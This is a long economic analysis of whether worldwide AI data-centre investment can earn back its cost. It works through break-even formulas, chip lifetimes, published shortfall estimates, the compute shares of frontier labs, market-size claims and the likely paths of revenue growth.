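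Worldwide AI capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This is almost 1% of world output, or 3% of US GDP. The 3% figure overstates AI's weight in the American economy because it divides worldwide spending by US output. Neither of Epoch AI's percentages can fairly be compared with estimates for the railway and telecom booms, which usually divide a country's investment by its own output.

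### The break-even formula

Suppose a company invests I dollars and wants a return of r a year. At that return, a dollar received a year from now is worth 1/(1 + r) today, and a dollar received in two years is worth 1/(1 + r)². If the assets bring in the same amount of cash, C, at the end of each year for L years, the value of all that cash today is:

C/(1 + r) + C/(1 + r)² + … + C/(1 + r)^L = C × (1 − (1 + r)^−L) / r

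The investment breaks even when this value equals I, so the cash needed each year is:

C = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

Banks use the same formula to set the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage.

Revenue has to be higher than C because some of it pays for electricity, repairs and staff. The cash margin is the share of revenue left after paying these running costs, before subtracting the cost of the assets. The yearly revenue needed is C divided by the cash margin.

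For a $1 trillion investment with a 10% return and a five-year life, the formula gives $1,000 billion × 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.621), or $264 billion a year. In the first year, $100 billion of this is the investors' return and $164 billion repays part of their investment, which is fully repaid by the end of the fifth year. At a 60% cash margin, the company needs $264 billion ÷ 0.6, or about $440 billion of revenue a year, which is 30% of the $1,464 billion that Gartner expects the world to spend on software in 2026.

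The next table shows the yearly revenue needed to break even on the same $1 trillion at other lifetimes and margins, with the share of 2026 software spending in brackets.

| Asset life | 40% margin | 60% margin | 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1,005 billion (69%) | $670 billion (46%) | $503 billion (34%) |
| 5 years | $659 billion (45%) | $440 billion (30%) | $330 billion (23%) |
| 6 years | $574 billion (39%) | $383 billion (26%) | $287 billion (20%) |
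| 10 years | $407 billion (28%) | $271 billion (19%) | $203 billion (14%) |

The required return matters less for assets this short-lived. With a five-year life and a 60% margin, break-even revenue is $385 billion at a 5% return and $497 billion at 15%.

A 60% cash margin is plausible for a cloud company. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 39% after depreciation. Its cash margin would be 60% if depreciation equaled 21% of sales. But renting out AI chips may be less profitable than AWS's older services, in which case 60% would be too high an assumption for new investment.

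The cloud company's revenue also differs from what final customers pay. Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of third-quarter revenue on computing. If cloud companies needed $440 billion in rent and all their tenants spent the same share of revenue on computing as Anthropic, they would need about $760 billion from customers, or 52% of software spending.

The $440 billion of annual revenue also covers only one year's purchases. A company that invests $1 trillion every year has five years' worth of assets by the fifth year and needs $2.2 trillion of revenue a year. The table applies the five-year, 60% case to the four largest builders, using the middle of their range for 2026 and Fitzgerald's $1 trillion for 2027.

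| Year of purchase | Capital expenditure | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $408 billion | $179 billion |
| 2026 | $730 billion | $321 billion |
| 2027 | $1,000 billion | $440 billion |
| All three years | $2,138 billion | $940 billion |

By 2028, these companies would need revenue of $940 billion a year, equal to 64% of 2026 software spending, to pay for three years of purchases. The same formula can be used to calculate how much investment a given revenue supports. The latest run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI total $131 billion. Even if all of it went to data centre owners at a 60% cash margin, it would support about $300 billion of investment, less than half of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

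### How long the chips last

Five years is a compromise between assets with very different lives. Alphabet said about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, whose parts last between seven and 40 years. The next table uses that mix and assumes the data centres last 20 years on average, with the return still at 10% and the margin at 60%.

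| Life of servers | Yearly revenue needed for $1 trillion | Share of 2026 software spending |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $504 billion | 34% |
| 5 years | $354 billion | 24% |
| 6 years | $317 billion | 22% |

Investment is shifting towards equipment that wears out sooner. Short-lived assets such as chips made up about 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). If chips last six years and buildings last 20, this shift raises the revenue needed per dollar invested by 16%. But chips can start generating revenue sooner than an unfinished building, which partly offsets their shorter life.

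Investors disagree about whether six years is realistic. Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that AI equipment lasts only two or three years. He estimated that the large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate for most servers to five and a half years.

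The choice of expected server life has a large effect on reported profit, because halving that life doubles annual depreciation. Break-even, however, depends on how long the servers actually earn money. A chip can still work in its sixth year but earn very little because newer chips do the same job more cheaply.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If rents fell to match, an owner would earn about 23% less from the same chip each year than the year before. A $1 trillion investment with a five-year life would then need $662 billion of revenue in its first year, falling to $232 billion in its fifth, instead of $440 billion every year. Even these figures assume that running costs fall as fast as rents, although an old chip's electricity bill does not fall that fast.

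Rents have not fallen this steadily. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting a graphics processor (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, had risen about 30% that year because computing capacity was scarce. Owners of older chips were therefore earning more from them, the opposite of what Burry's argument implies. The Information later reported unsold servers and falling rental rates, so the shortage seems to have eased. A six-year life is easier to defend while capacity is scarce, and the builders intend their plans for 2027 to end the shortage.

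In October 2026 Gartner warned that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030. An impairment is a loss a company records when an asset becomes worth less than its value in the accounts, which is more likely if the company bought the asset at a high price. Gartner expects spending on AI servers alone to rise from $528 billion in 2026 to $957 billion in 2027, partly because memory has become more expensive.

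### The published estimates

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published the best-known early estimate in *AI's $200B Question* (2023). He started with Nvidia's data centre chip sales, then about $50 billion a year. He doubled this to cover energy and other data centre costs, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin, which gave a required revenue of $200 billion. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), he repeated the calculation with chip sales of $150 billion a year and got $600 billion. After subtracting generous guesses for actual AI revenue, he put the shortfall at $125 billion in the first article and $500 billion in the second.

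Cahn's totals are the revenue that one year's chips must generate over their whole life. Spread over five years, $600 billion is $120 billion a year. But if buyers purchase the same number of chips each year, they eventually have five years' worth in use, which together must generate $600 billion a year. Comparing his total with a single year's revenue is fair once purchases have levelled off, but it overstates the shortfall while they are still growing fast. His method also understates the revenue needed because it leaves out the return investors require for waiting to get their money back.

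In its *Technology Report 2025*, the consulting firm Bain & Company estimated how much computing the world would want by 2030 and concluded that building it would take about $500 billion of capital expenditure a year. Cloud companies can normally sustain capital expenditure of about a quarter of their revenue, so Bain calculated that this spending would require $2 trillion of revenue a year. It expected the available money to fall $800 billion short of that.

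Bain's rule requires more revenue than the break-even formula. Under the formula, an industry that invests $500 billion a year in assets with a five-year life needs about $1.1 trillion of yearly revenue to earn a 10% return at a 60% margin. Bain's requirement is higher because its ratio reflects the whole cost structure of a cloud company, while the formula covers only the new assets and the cost of running them.

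JPMorgan analysts calculated in November 2025 that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity". Relative to the sum invested, roughly $5 trillion, this is the least demanding of the recent estimates. If the revenue lasts forever, the formula reduces to I × r, which gives $500 billion of cash a year, a 77% margin on JPMorgan's $650 billion. At the same margin, assets that last five years would require about $1.7 trillion of revenue a year. JPMorgan's figure therefore works only if the margin is still 77% after paying to replace worn-out chips, which would be very high for a business of this kind.

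| Estimate | Investment | Main assumption | Revenue needed | Share of 2026 software spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, 2023 | Chip sales of $50 billion a year | Costs double the chip price, 50% margin | $200 billion over the chips' life | 14% |
| Cahn, 2024 | Chip sales of $150 billion a year | Same | $600 billion over the chips' life | 41% |
| Bain, 2025 | $500 billion a year by 2030 | Investment is a quarter of revenue | $2 trillion a year | 137% |
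| JPMorgan, 2025 | Roughly $5 trillion through 2030 | 10% return, revenue lasts for ever | $650 billion a year | 44% |

AI revenue has grown greatly since Cahn first wrote, but so has investment. By June 2026, customers were spending about $175 billion a year on generative AI by Exponential View's count, close to Cahn's original $200 billion. Dubach estimated that AI chips, including those from Nvidia's rivals, were selling at a pace of about $254 billion a year that spring. By Cahn's method, those sales would require $1.0 trillion of revenue, about $840 billion more than customers were spending.

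The four largest builders plan to spend $730 billion in 2026, far more than the $500 billion a year that Bain expected the whole world to need by 2030. At Bain's ratio of revenue to investment, that spending would require $2.9 trillion of revenue, about twice what the world spends on software. This test is too strict for companies that can also pay for data centres with income from advertising and retail, but it would be reasonable for a company that only rents out computing capacity.

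### What cloud growth already pays for

All these estimates compare new investment with AI revenue. Another approach is to check whether the builders' cloud sales are growing fast enough to cover that investment, whoever the customers are.

AWS's sales rose 39.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, adding about $52 billion to its annualized revenue. If AWS's share of Amazon's capital expenditure is the same for the whole year as in the third quarter, it will invest about $143 billion in 2026. Assuming Alphabet's mix of assets, servers that last six years and a 60% margin, AWS would need about $45 billion of additional revenue a year to break even on that investment, so it is growing about as fast as it needs to. If its servers last five years, it would need $51 billion, which its current growth just covers. If they last three years, it would need $72 billion.

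Whether Microsoft breaks even depends on how much of its business the new capacity supports. Under the same assumptions, it needs about $57 billion of additional revenue to break even on its $170 billion of investment, three-quarters of which is in short-lived assets. The annualized revenue of Azure, its cloud platform, grew by about $43 billion over the year. The larger division that contains Azure and Microsoft's office software added about $61 billion, though part of that came from products that need few AI chips.

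This test is easier for the builders to pass than the published estimates because it counts all cloud revenue, including ordinary storage and databases. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of these older services. The test also counts rent from AI providers, some of which they pay with investors' money. It compares 2026 investment with growth that came largely from capacity built earlier, so growth over the next two years matters more than growth over the last one. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% in 2027 would add $74 billion of revenue, enough on these assumptions to support about $230 billion of AWS investment.

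### Who uses the computing

Comparing all AI investment with frontier providers' revenue assumes that those providers use all the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The shares below assume that 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation.

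| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | at least 6% |
| xAI | 0.6 million to 0.7 million | 4% |
| Google DeepMind | a little under 2 million | about 12% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | about 1 million | about 6% |

The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably rented. An estimate based on reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 gave a similar result. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are much rougher, because their parent companies also use AI chips to rank posts, choose advertisements and, at Google, serve cloud customers.

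The world total is also uncertain because data centres need time to install chips. Sellers had shipped the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, but only 12 million if it takes six, which would put OpenAI's share at 14%.

If frontier developers use at most half the capacity, revenue from model access has to cover at most half the investment. For $1 trillion of investment, this reduces the required rent from $440 billion a year to at most $220 billion, or 15% of software spending. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of world capacity, so their share of the $440 billion would be $66 billion to $88 billion a year.

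These shares cover existing capacity, and the two companies are likely to take a larger share of new capacity. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year up to 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two companies start with a combined 20% of world capacity and both keep growing fourfold a year while world capacity keeps tripling. The table extends this example to show the companies' combined share of the capacity added each year, with world capacity starting at 100.

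| Year | OpenAI and Anthropic | World | Share of all capacity | Share of capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 100 | 20% | not applicable |
| 1 | 80 | 300 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 320 | 900 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 1,280 | 2,700 | 47% | 53% |

In this example, the two companies would have to pay for 30% of the first year's investment and more than half of the third year's. If $1 trillion is invested each year, they would owe annual rent of $132 billion on the first year's assets, $176 billion on the second's and $235 billion on the third's. The allowance for other users is therefore large today but shrinks quickly if frontier providers keep growing faster than everyone else. OpenAI's run rate has been flat this autumn, which suggests it may not keep growing that fast.

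The four builders' actual spending in 2026, $730 billion, requires $321 billion of revenue a year. At a 30% share, OpenAI and Anthropic would owe $96 billion of that in rent. If both had Anthropic's third-quarter costs, they would need about $166 billion of additional revenue from customers to pay it. Their combined run rate rose by about $101 billion between the start of the year and the latest figures. In the year after the new capacity opens, they would have to add considerably more than they did in 2026, a year of exceptional growth.

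That $166 billion is 11% of 2026 software spending. Without the allowance for other users, the same calculation gives about $550 billion, or 38%, which is an implausible amount for two companies to earn. The lower figure is still demanding, and it relies on Epoch AI's tentative estimates and on other users paying for their 70%.

Some of those users also sell AI, including smaller developers and companies that host open-weight models. Others, such as Meta, earn revenue that isn't counted as software spending. To break even on its $140 billion of capital expenditure, Meta would need about $44 billion of additional revenue a year, assuming Alphabet's mix of assets, a six-year server life and a 60% margin. Its revenue rose 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). This added about $53 billion at an annual rate, so AI would have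 to account for more than 80% of the growth. Meta's revenue had also grown 26% in the third quarter of 2025, when the company was investing about half as much.

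## Forecasts of demand: whether software budgets are the limit

OpenAI and Anthropic would need about $166 billion more in annual revenue to pay for their likely share of the data centres built in 2026. Gartner expects software spending to grow by $215 billion in 2027. If the $166 billion came entirely from software budgets, it would use up 77% of that growth, unless customers dropped older products to pay for it.

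Frontier providers now receive about 7% of software spending, which optimists take as a sign that the providers' growth has barely started. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who wrote "We are so early" and pointed to the almost $1.5 trillion that businesses outside China spend on enterprise software each year. This is good news for providers only if businesses are willing to take money from products they already use, and if providers can keep that money as cheaper models improve.

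Pessimists think AI investment has grown faster than demand. In a pessimistic scenario from the financial data company ION Analytics, most businesses switch to cheaper models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fight a price war over the few customers who still need the best ones. Anthropic could not reach its projected 2028 revenue of $200 billion under those conditions. But that projection is about 10% of what software spending would be in 2028 if it kept growing at the pace Gartner forecasts for 2027. Software budgets are large enough to cover it, so the pessimistic case depends on competition and falling prices.

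Investors' valuations of AI companies are harder to justify from software budgets alone. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, a presentation from August 2026, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, worked backwards from the $2 trillion valuation rumoured for Anthropic before its listing. If investors want a return of 10% a year, the company must be worth $5.2 trillion after ten years. Damodaran calculates that this would take about $1.2 trillion in annual revenue, with 30% left as profit after tax. That revenue equals 82% of software spending in 2026, or just under a third of it in 2036 if the market grows 10% a year. For all AI companies together, he puts the required revenue at $5 trillion, more than the entire software market would be by then. Valuations like these make sense only if AI companies also earn a lot from outside software budgets.

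### The $30 trillion market

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026) defines this term as the revenue a company would earn in a year if it won every customer in its market. Anthropic reportedly counted the value of all the work that AI models could do, so the figure is about 20 times what the world spends on software and about a quarter of world output.

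An analyst could estimate the size of the market by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by their average pay and by the share of their work a model could do. If a country has a million accountants, each paid $80,000 a year, and models could do half of their work, accounting adds $40 billion to the market. The analyst would then add the amounts for law, engineering, back-office work and other occupations.

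The result is an upper limit because it assumes that every employer hands over all of this work, one company wins all of it, and that company can charge as much as the employees cost. Even with complete adoption, competition would make that price very hard to sustain.

Suppose a task costs an employer $1,000 in wages and a model can do it with 20 million tokens. At $0.70 per million tokens, about the average price businesses paid for closed models in September, the task costs $14. A provider without rivals might charge several hundred dollars. But when several providers can do the same task, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to the cost of running the model. The market estimate includes the full $1,000, but the provider receives $14 and the employer saves $986. The employer may not keep that saving for long, because competitors who save as much can lower their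 prices.

If providers received 1.4% of the whole $30 trillion, as in this example, they would earn $420 billion a year, or 29% of software spending in 2026. The token count is invented, and customers would probably order more work at that price. But the example shows how a market measured in wages can shrink to the size of a software market even if AI does all the work.

Prices for models of a given ability have already fallen sharply. Tunguz notes that OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023, and that a model of that class cost less than $3 by 2026. Damodaran expects the costs of basic AI products to keep falling but thinks costs will be harder to cut for products that replace highly paid staff, because each improvement needs more computing. Providers of such products may therefore be able to keep charging high prices, though competition would still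 limit their profit.

Customers can also become competitors. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that models built for a single industry on cheaper open-source systems could take much of the market. *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* (Sahoo, 2026) gives the example of Thomson Reuters, which spent about $40 million over two years building its own model on Alibaba's free Qwen model. Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, CoCounsel, still runs mostly on Claude, so Anthropic has kept the customer but has less room to raise its prices.

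Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by counting all travel by private car and public transport, and SpaceX recently claimed $28.5 trillion. Claiming a huge market makes a company's plan look modest. Sahoo calculates that Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 is about 0.65% of a $30 trillion market, which sounds much easier than almost doubling revenue two years in a row. Brunicki expects professional investors to ignore the $30 trillion figure and build their own forecasts from Anthropic's contracts and products.

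Anthropic's public prospectus contains better evidence of demand. According to Fried, half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and in the third quarter these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it. For a company with expenses of $20 billion a year, 0.1% is $20 million. Spending could rise, but the small percentage exaggerates the room for growth because total expenses include raw materials, rent and interest, which no model can replace.

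Anthropic's prospectus attributes 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, to customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts think much of this came from distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Customers who do this may be building cheaper models that will later compete with Anthropic's.

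### Cheaper software and elastic demand

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *When AI Day of Reckoning?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that AI might pay for itself without drawing much money from wage budgets. He puts global software spending at $1 trillion to $2 trillion a year. He reasons that coding seems to be the most promising use of AI, so large savings on software could plausibly justify the roughly $0.5 trillion that companies invested in AI the year before. Worldwide AI investment has since approached $1 trillion a year, so the savings would now have to be about twice as large.

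Hanson's argument relies on elastic demand (a price elasticity above 1), so that cheaper software raises total spending. He expects that if the total cost of software halved, spending on it would more than double. He reasons that most companies have many software projects they would like to do but can't afford.

With a constant price elasticity e, halving the price multiplies the amount of software bought by 2^e and total spending by 2^(e − 1).

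| Elasticity | Software bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 2.5 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times |

Hanson's prediction needs an elasticity of demand above 2, so one just above 1 is not enough. Gil's guess that demand for great software developers is 10 to 100 times the supply offers some support. Neither writer measures the elasticity. Ramp's data for October imply an elasticity of about 1.1 for tokens, but tokens are a different product from finished software and may follow a different pattern.

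Hanson also points out that cheap code does not necessarily mean cheap software, because companies must still decide what to build, test it, maintain it and help people use it. If writing code is 30% of the cost of software and AI makes it 80% cheaper, the total cost falls by only 24%. At an elasticity of 2, spending would then rise by 32%, whereas it would double if the total cost halved.

Hanson added a more precise estimate in April after a conversation with the programmer Bram Cohen. He sees about an even chance that software spending will grow by a factor of two to three over the next decade and that 10% to 20% of it, or $400 billion to $600 billion a year, will go to AI. He expects AI revenue from all other industries to match that amount, for a total of about $1 trillion a year.

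These forecasts require software spending to double or triple in a decade. That is growth of 7% to 12% a year, slower than the 14.6% Gartner forecasts for 2027, and frontier providers already receive about 7% of software spending. However, the revenue may come too late for the four largest builders. They would need $940 billion a year by 2028 to cover three years of purchases, but Hanson's $1 trillion might not arrive until the mid-2030s. Ordinary cloud customers will supply part of the $940 billion, but much of the new capacity is for AI.

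Hanson argues that because software projects take six to nine months and companies need one to three years to reorganise, spending should speed up within about three years of a consensus that AI makes software much cheaper. If it doesn't, he expects a crash. One reader replied that AI's coding ability had improved dramatically in the previous three months, which would mean the three years have only just begun.

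Higher prices may account for more than half of the growth of about 15% that Gartner forecasts for 2026. Growth from price increases is not evidence for Hanson's mechanism, which works through lower costs and larger volumes.

### How long revenue can keep multiplying

Epoch AI's You and Bye report that the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and rose another 3.5 times by August 2026. They combine the two companies because some of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI. Technology companies with revenue above $1 billion rarely grow by more than 100% a year, so even one such year would have been unusual.

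You and Bye see a serious case for a slowdown. Improvements become harder to find, products mature and most of the likely customers eventually sign up, so revenue might go from tripling each year to doubling, then to growing by 50% and finally by the 20% to 30% typical of large technology companies. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022 and passed an annualized $1 billion in 2023 after ChatGPT appeared, but growth slowed to threefold the next year. The surge of 2026 may likewise come from a single advance, the coding agents that became much more useful around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

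Their case against a slowdown is that more such advances may follow. If models learn to complete large projects or do office work beyond coding, each new ability could bring in new customers. Revenue would also keep growing for some time even if models stopped improving, because many businesses have yet to adopt existing ones. You and Bye say that if combined revenue passed $300 billion by August 2027 and progress then stopped, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Adoption alone would have to more than triple revenue, and they don't support this claim with a detailed model.

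In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

The table shows when the two companies' combined revenue would reach a quarter of software spending. The calculation starts from their latest run rates, which total $131 billion, and assumes that software spending keeps growing by 14.6% a year from its pace of about $1,560 billion a year at the end of 2026. A quarter of that pace is $390 billion. If revenue is multiplied by g each year, it reaches a quarter of software spending in ln(390/131) ÷ ln(g/1.146) years.

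| Revenue growth | Years needed | Date | Combined revenue by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripling each year | 1.1 | early 2028 | about $455 billion |
| Doubling each year | 2.0 | late 2028 | about $510 billion |
| 50% a year | 4.1 | end of 2030 | about $680 billion |

At 25% annual growth, typical of a mature technology company, AI revenue would take more than twelve years to catch up with software spending, because it would be growing only slightly faster. You and Bye note that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would reach the size of the world economy in about six years. They do not consider this a reasonable forecast, but it shows that growth must slow before then unless AI transforms the whole economy.

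Recent accounts suggest that the slowdown has begun. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined quarterly revenue rose by 60% to 90% in the second quarter of 2026, depending on OpenAI's unpublished first-quarter figure, and by 48% in the third. Year-end estimates imply a rise of 20% to 32% in the fourth quarter, which would double or triple revenue if it continued for a year. Part of that rise comes from OpenAI's growth in August and September. If OpenAI's run rate stayed flat for another year while Anthropic's doubled, the total would grow by 62%.

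Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter mainly to its products. Users disliked several Claude models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and some people also blamed the season. He expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter, and Anthropic's October jump fits that view. But competition between the two companies should mostly shift revenue from one to the other, so it does not explain why their combined growth has slowed.

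Forecasts for Anthropic alone vary widely. In late October, capefearadvisors projected next year's revenue at about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, and $193 billion at the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the prospectus. Anthropic's run rate reached about $81 billion at the end of that month, so the low projection now implies almost no further growth.

### Which budgets pay for AI

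No published accounts trace AI spending back to the budgets it came from, but there are clues for each of the main possibilities.

Gartner's forecasts imply that non-AI software spending will fall in 2027, but this is weak evidence that customers are giving up older software. The fall may only reflect vendors adding AI to existing products.

Services contracts may be easier to cut. Gil reports that when companies shrink their customer support teams because of AI, they end contracts with outsourcing firms first, since those workers are not on their own payroll. India and the Philippines, where many of these firms operate, could therefore lose work before richer countries do. Ramp's data fit this account, because the share of AI spending that comes from customer service and support teams has grown quickly since June. Any losses are still too small to shrink the IT services market, which Gartner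 expects to keep growing in 2027.

Savings on hiring are harder to see because they come from jobs that companies never create. Several chief executives of larger start-ups told Gil that they planned to keep headcount flat while revenue grew, and some companies have begun to ask how much they should spend on tokens relative to salaries. Gil thinks AI companies are selling "units of labor". Vendors of older customer service software charge for each employee who uses it, while newer companies such as Sierra and Decagon sell agents that do the work themselves.

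At a few companies, AI spending per employee is already a large fraction of the cost of an engineer. In June, the top 1% of Ramp's businesses were spending $89,000 a year per employee on AI, which is 40% of the $224,000 that Tunguz gives as the cost of a senior software engineer. By October the figure had reached $122,000, or 55%. Tunguz sets out three possible paths for AI spending per engineer.

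| Scenario | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2029 spending as share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling token prices dominate | $90,000 | $106,000 | $118,000 | $106,000 | 41% |
| Growth at the top 1% tapers off | $90,000 | $164,000 | $259,000 | $363,000 | 140% |
| Other companies catch up with Anthropic | $90,000 | $258,000 | $444,000 | $596,000 | 230% |

Tunguz chose these percentages himself, so they illustrate a range and are not forecasts. October's figure already exceeds the peak of the first path, but Ramp's data cover all employees, while his scenarios cover only engineers.

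An ordinary software budget could not cover $122,000 per employee, so the top 1% of companies must be finding the money elsewhere. Many of them are start-ups funded by venture capital, so some of their AI spending is investors' money. They are therefore an uncertain guide to what businesses in general would pay out of wages. The median business on Ramp spent at an annual rate of $137 per employee in June, which it could cover without cutting anything.

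Many businesses in Menlo's survey also overspent their AI budgets, so at least some of the money was an addition to their technology budgets. They could take it from profit for a year or two, but would eventually need a return on it.

### Whether buyers profit

*The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before, though spending on AI rose severalfold over roughly the same period. If most customers gain nothing they can measure, many might stop paying once the novelty wears off or budgets tighten.

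The finding is less alarming for providers than it appears, because McKinsey counted companies rather than dollars, and a small minority of businesses do most of the spending. The 63% of companies that reported no effect could therefore include most light users yet supply little of the providers' revenue.

Small spending also produces effects too small to notice. If a company with expenses of $20 billion spends $20 million on AI and gets three times that, $60 million, in benefit, its profit rises by $40 million, or 0.2% of its expenses. A change in fuel prices or exchange rates could easily hide that gain.

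The ninefold increase in existing customers' spending on Anthropic suggests that the heaviest users find its products worth paying for. It doesn't prove that they profit from them, because companies may be experimenting, copying competitors or failing to control their employees' usage. Microsoft's decision to cut its use of Claude shows that large buyers can reconsider.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would expect slow returns. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it has effects will depend on changes in people and organisations. A company might receive a better model overnight and still need years to change who checks its work, who is responsible for mistakes and how departments cooperate.

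They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. Programming is unusually easy to verify because a developer can run the code. Engineering teams account for most of the AI spending on Ramp, so providers earn the most where work is easiest to check. Gil similarly expects AI to take over first the work whose results can be tested quickly. If other office work is harder to check, coding revenue may not predict how quickly revenue from that work will grow.

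Customer service spending on Ramp has grown rapidly, which is some evidence against this view because customer service work is harder to verify than code. But this spending is still much smaller than engineering spending, and a few months of growth is too little to tell whether companies have reorganised around the technology or are only trying it.

The market could eventually be very large even if adoption is slow, but slow adoption is a problem for investors buying equipment now. Hanson estimates that companies may keep their old software for up to ten years. A server installed in 2026 and used for six years would be taken out of service in 2032, before some of those companies had switched.
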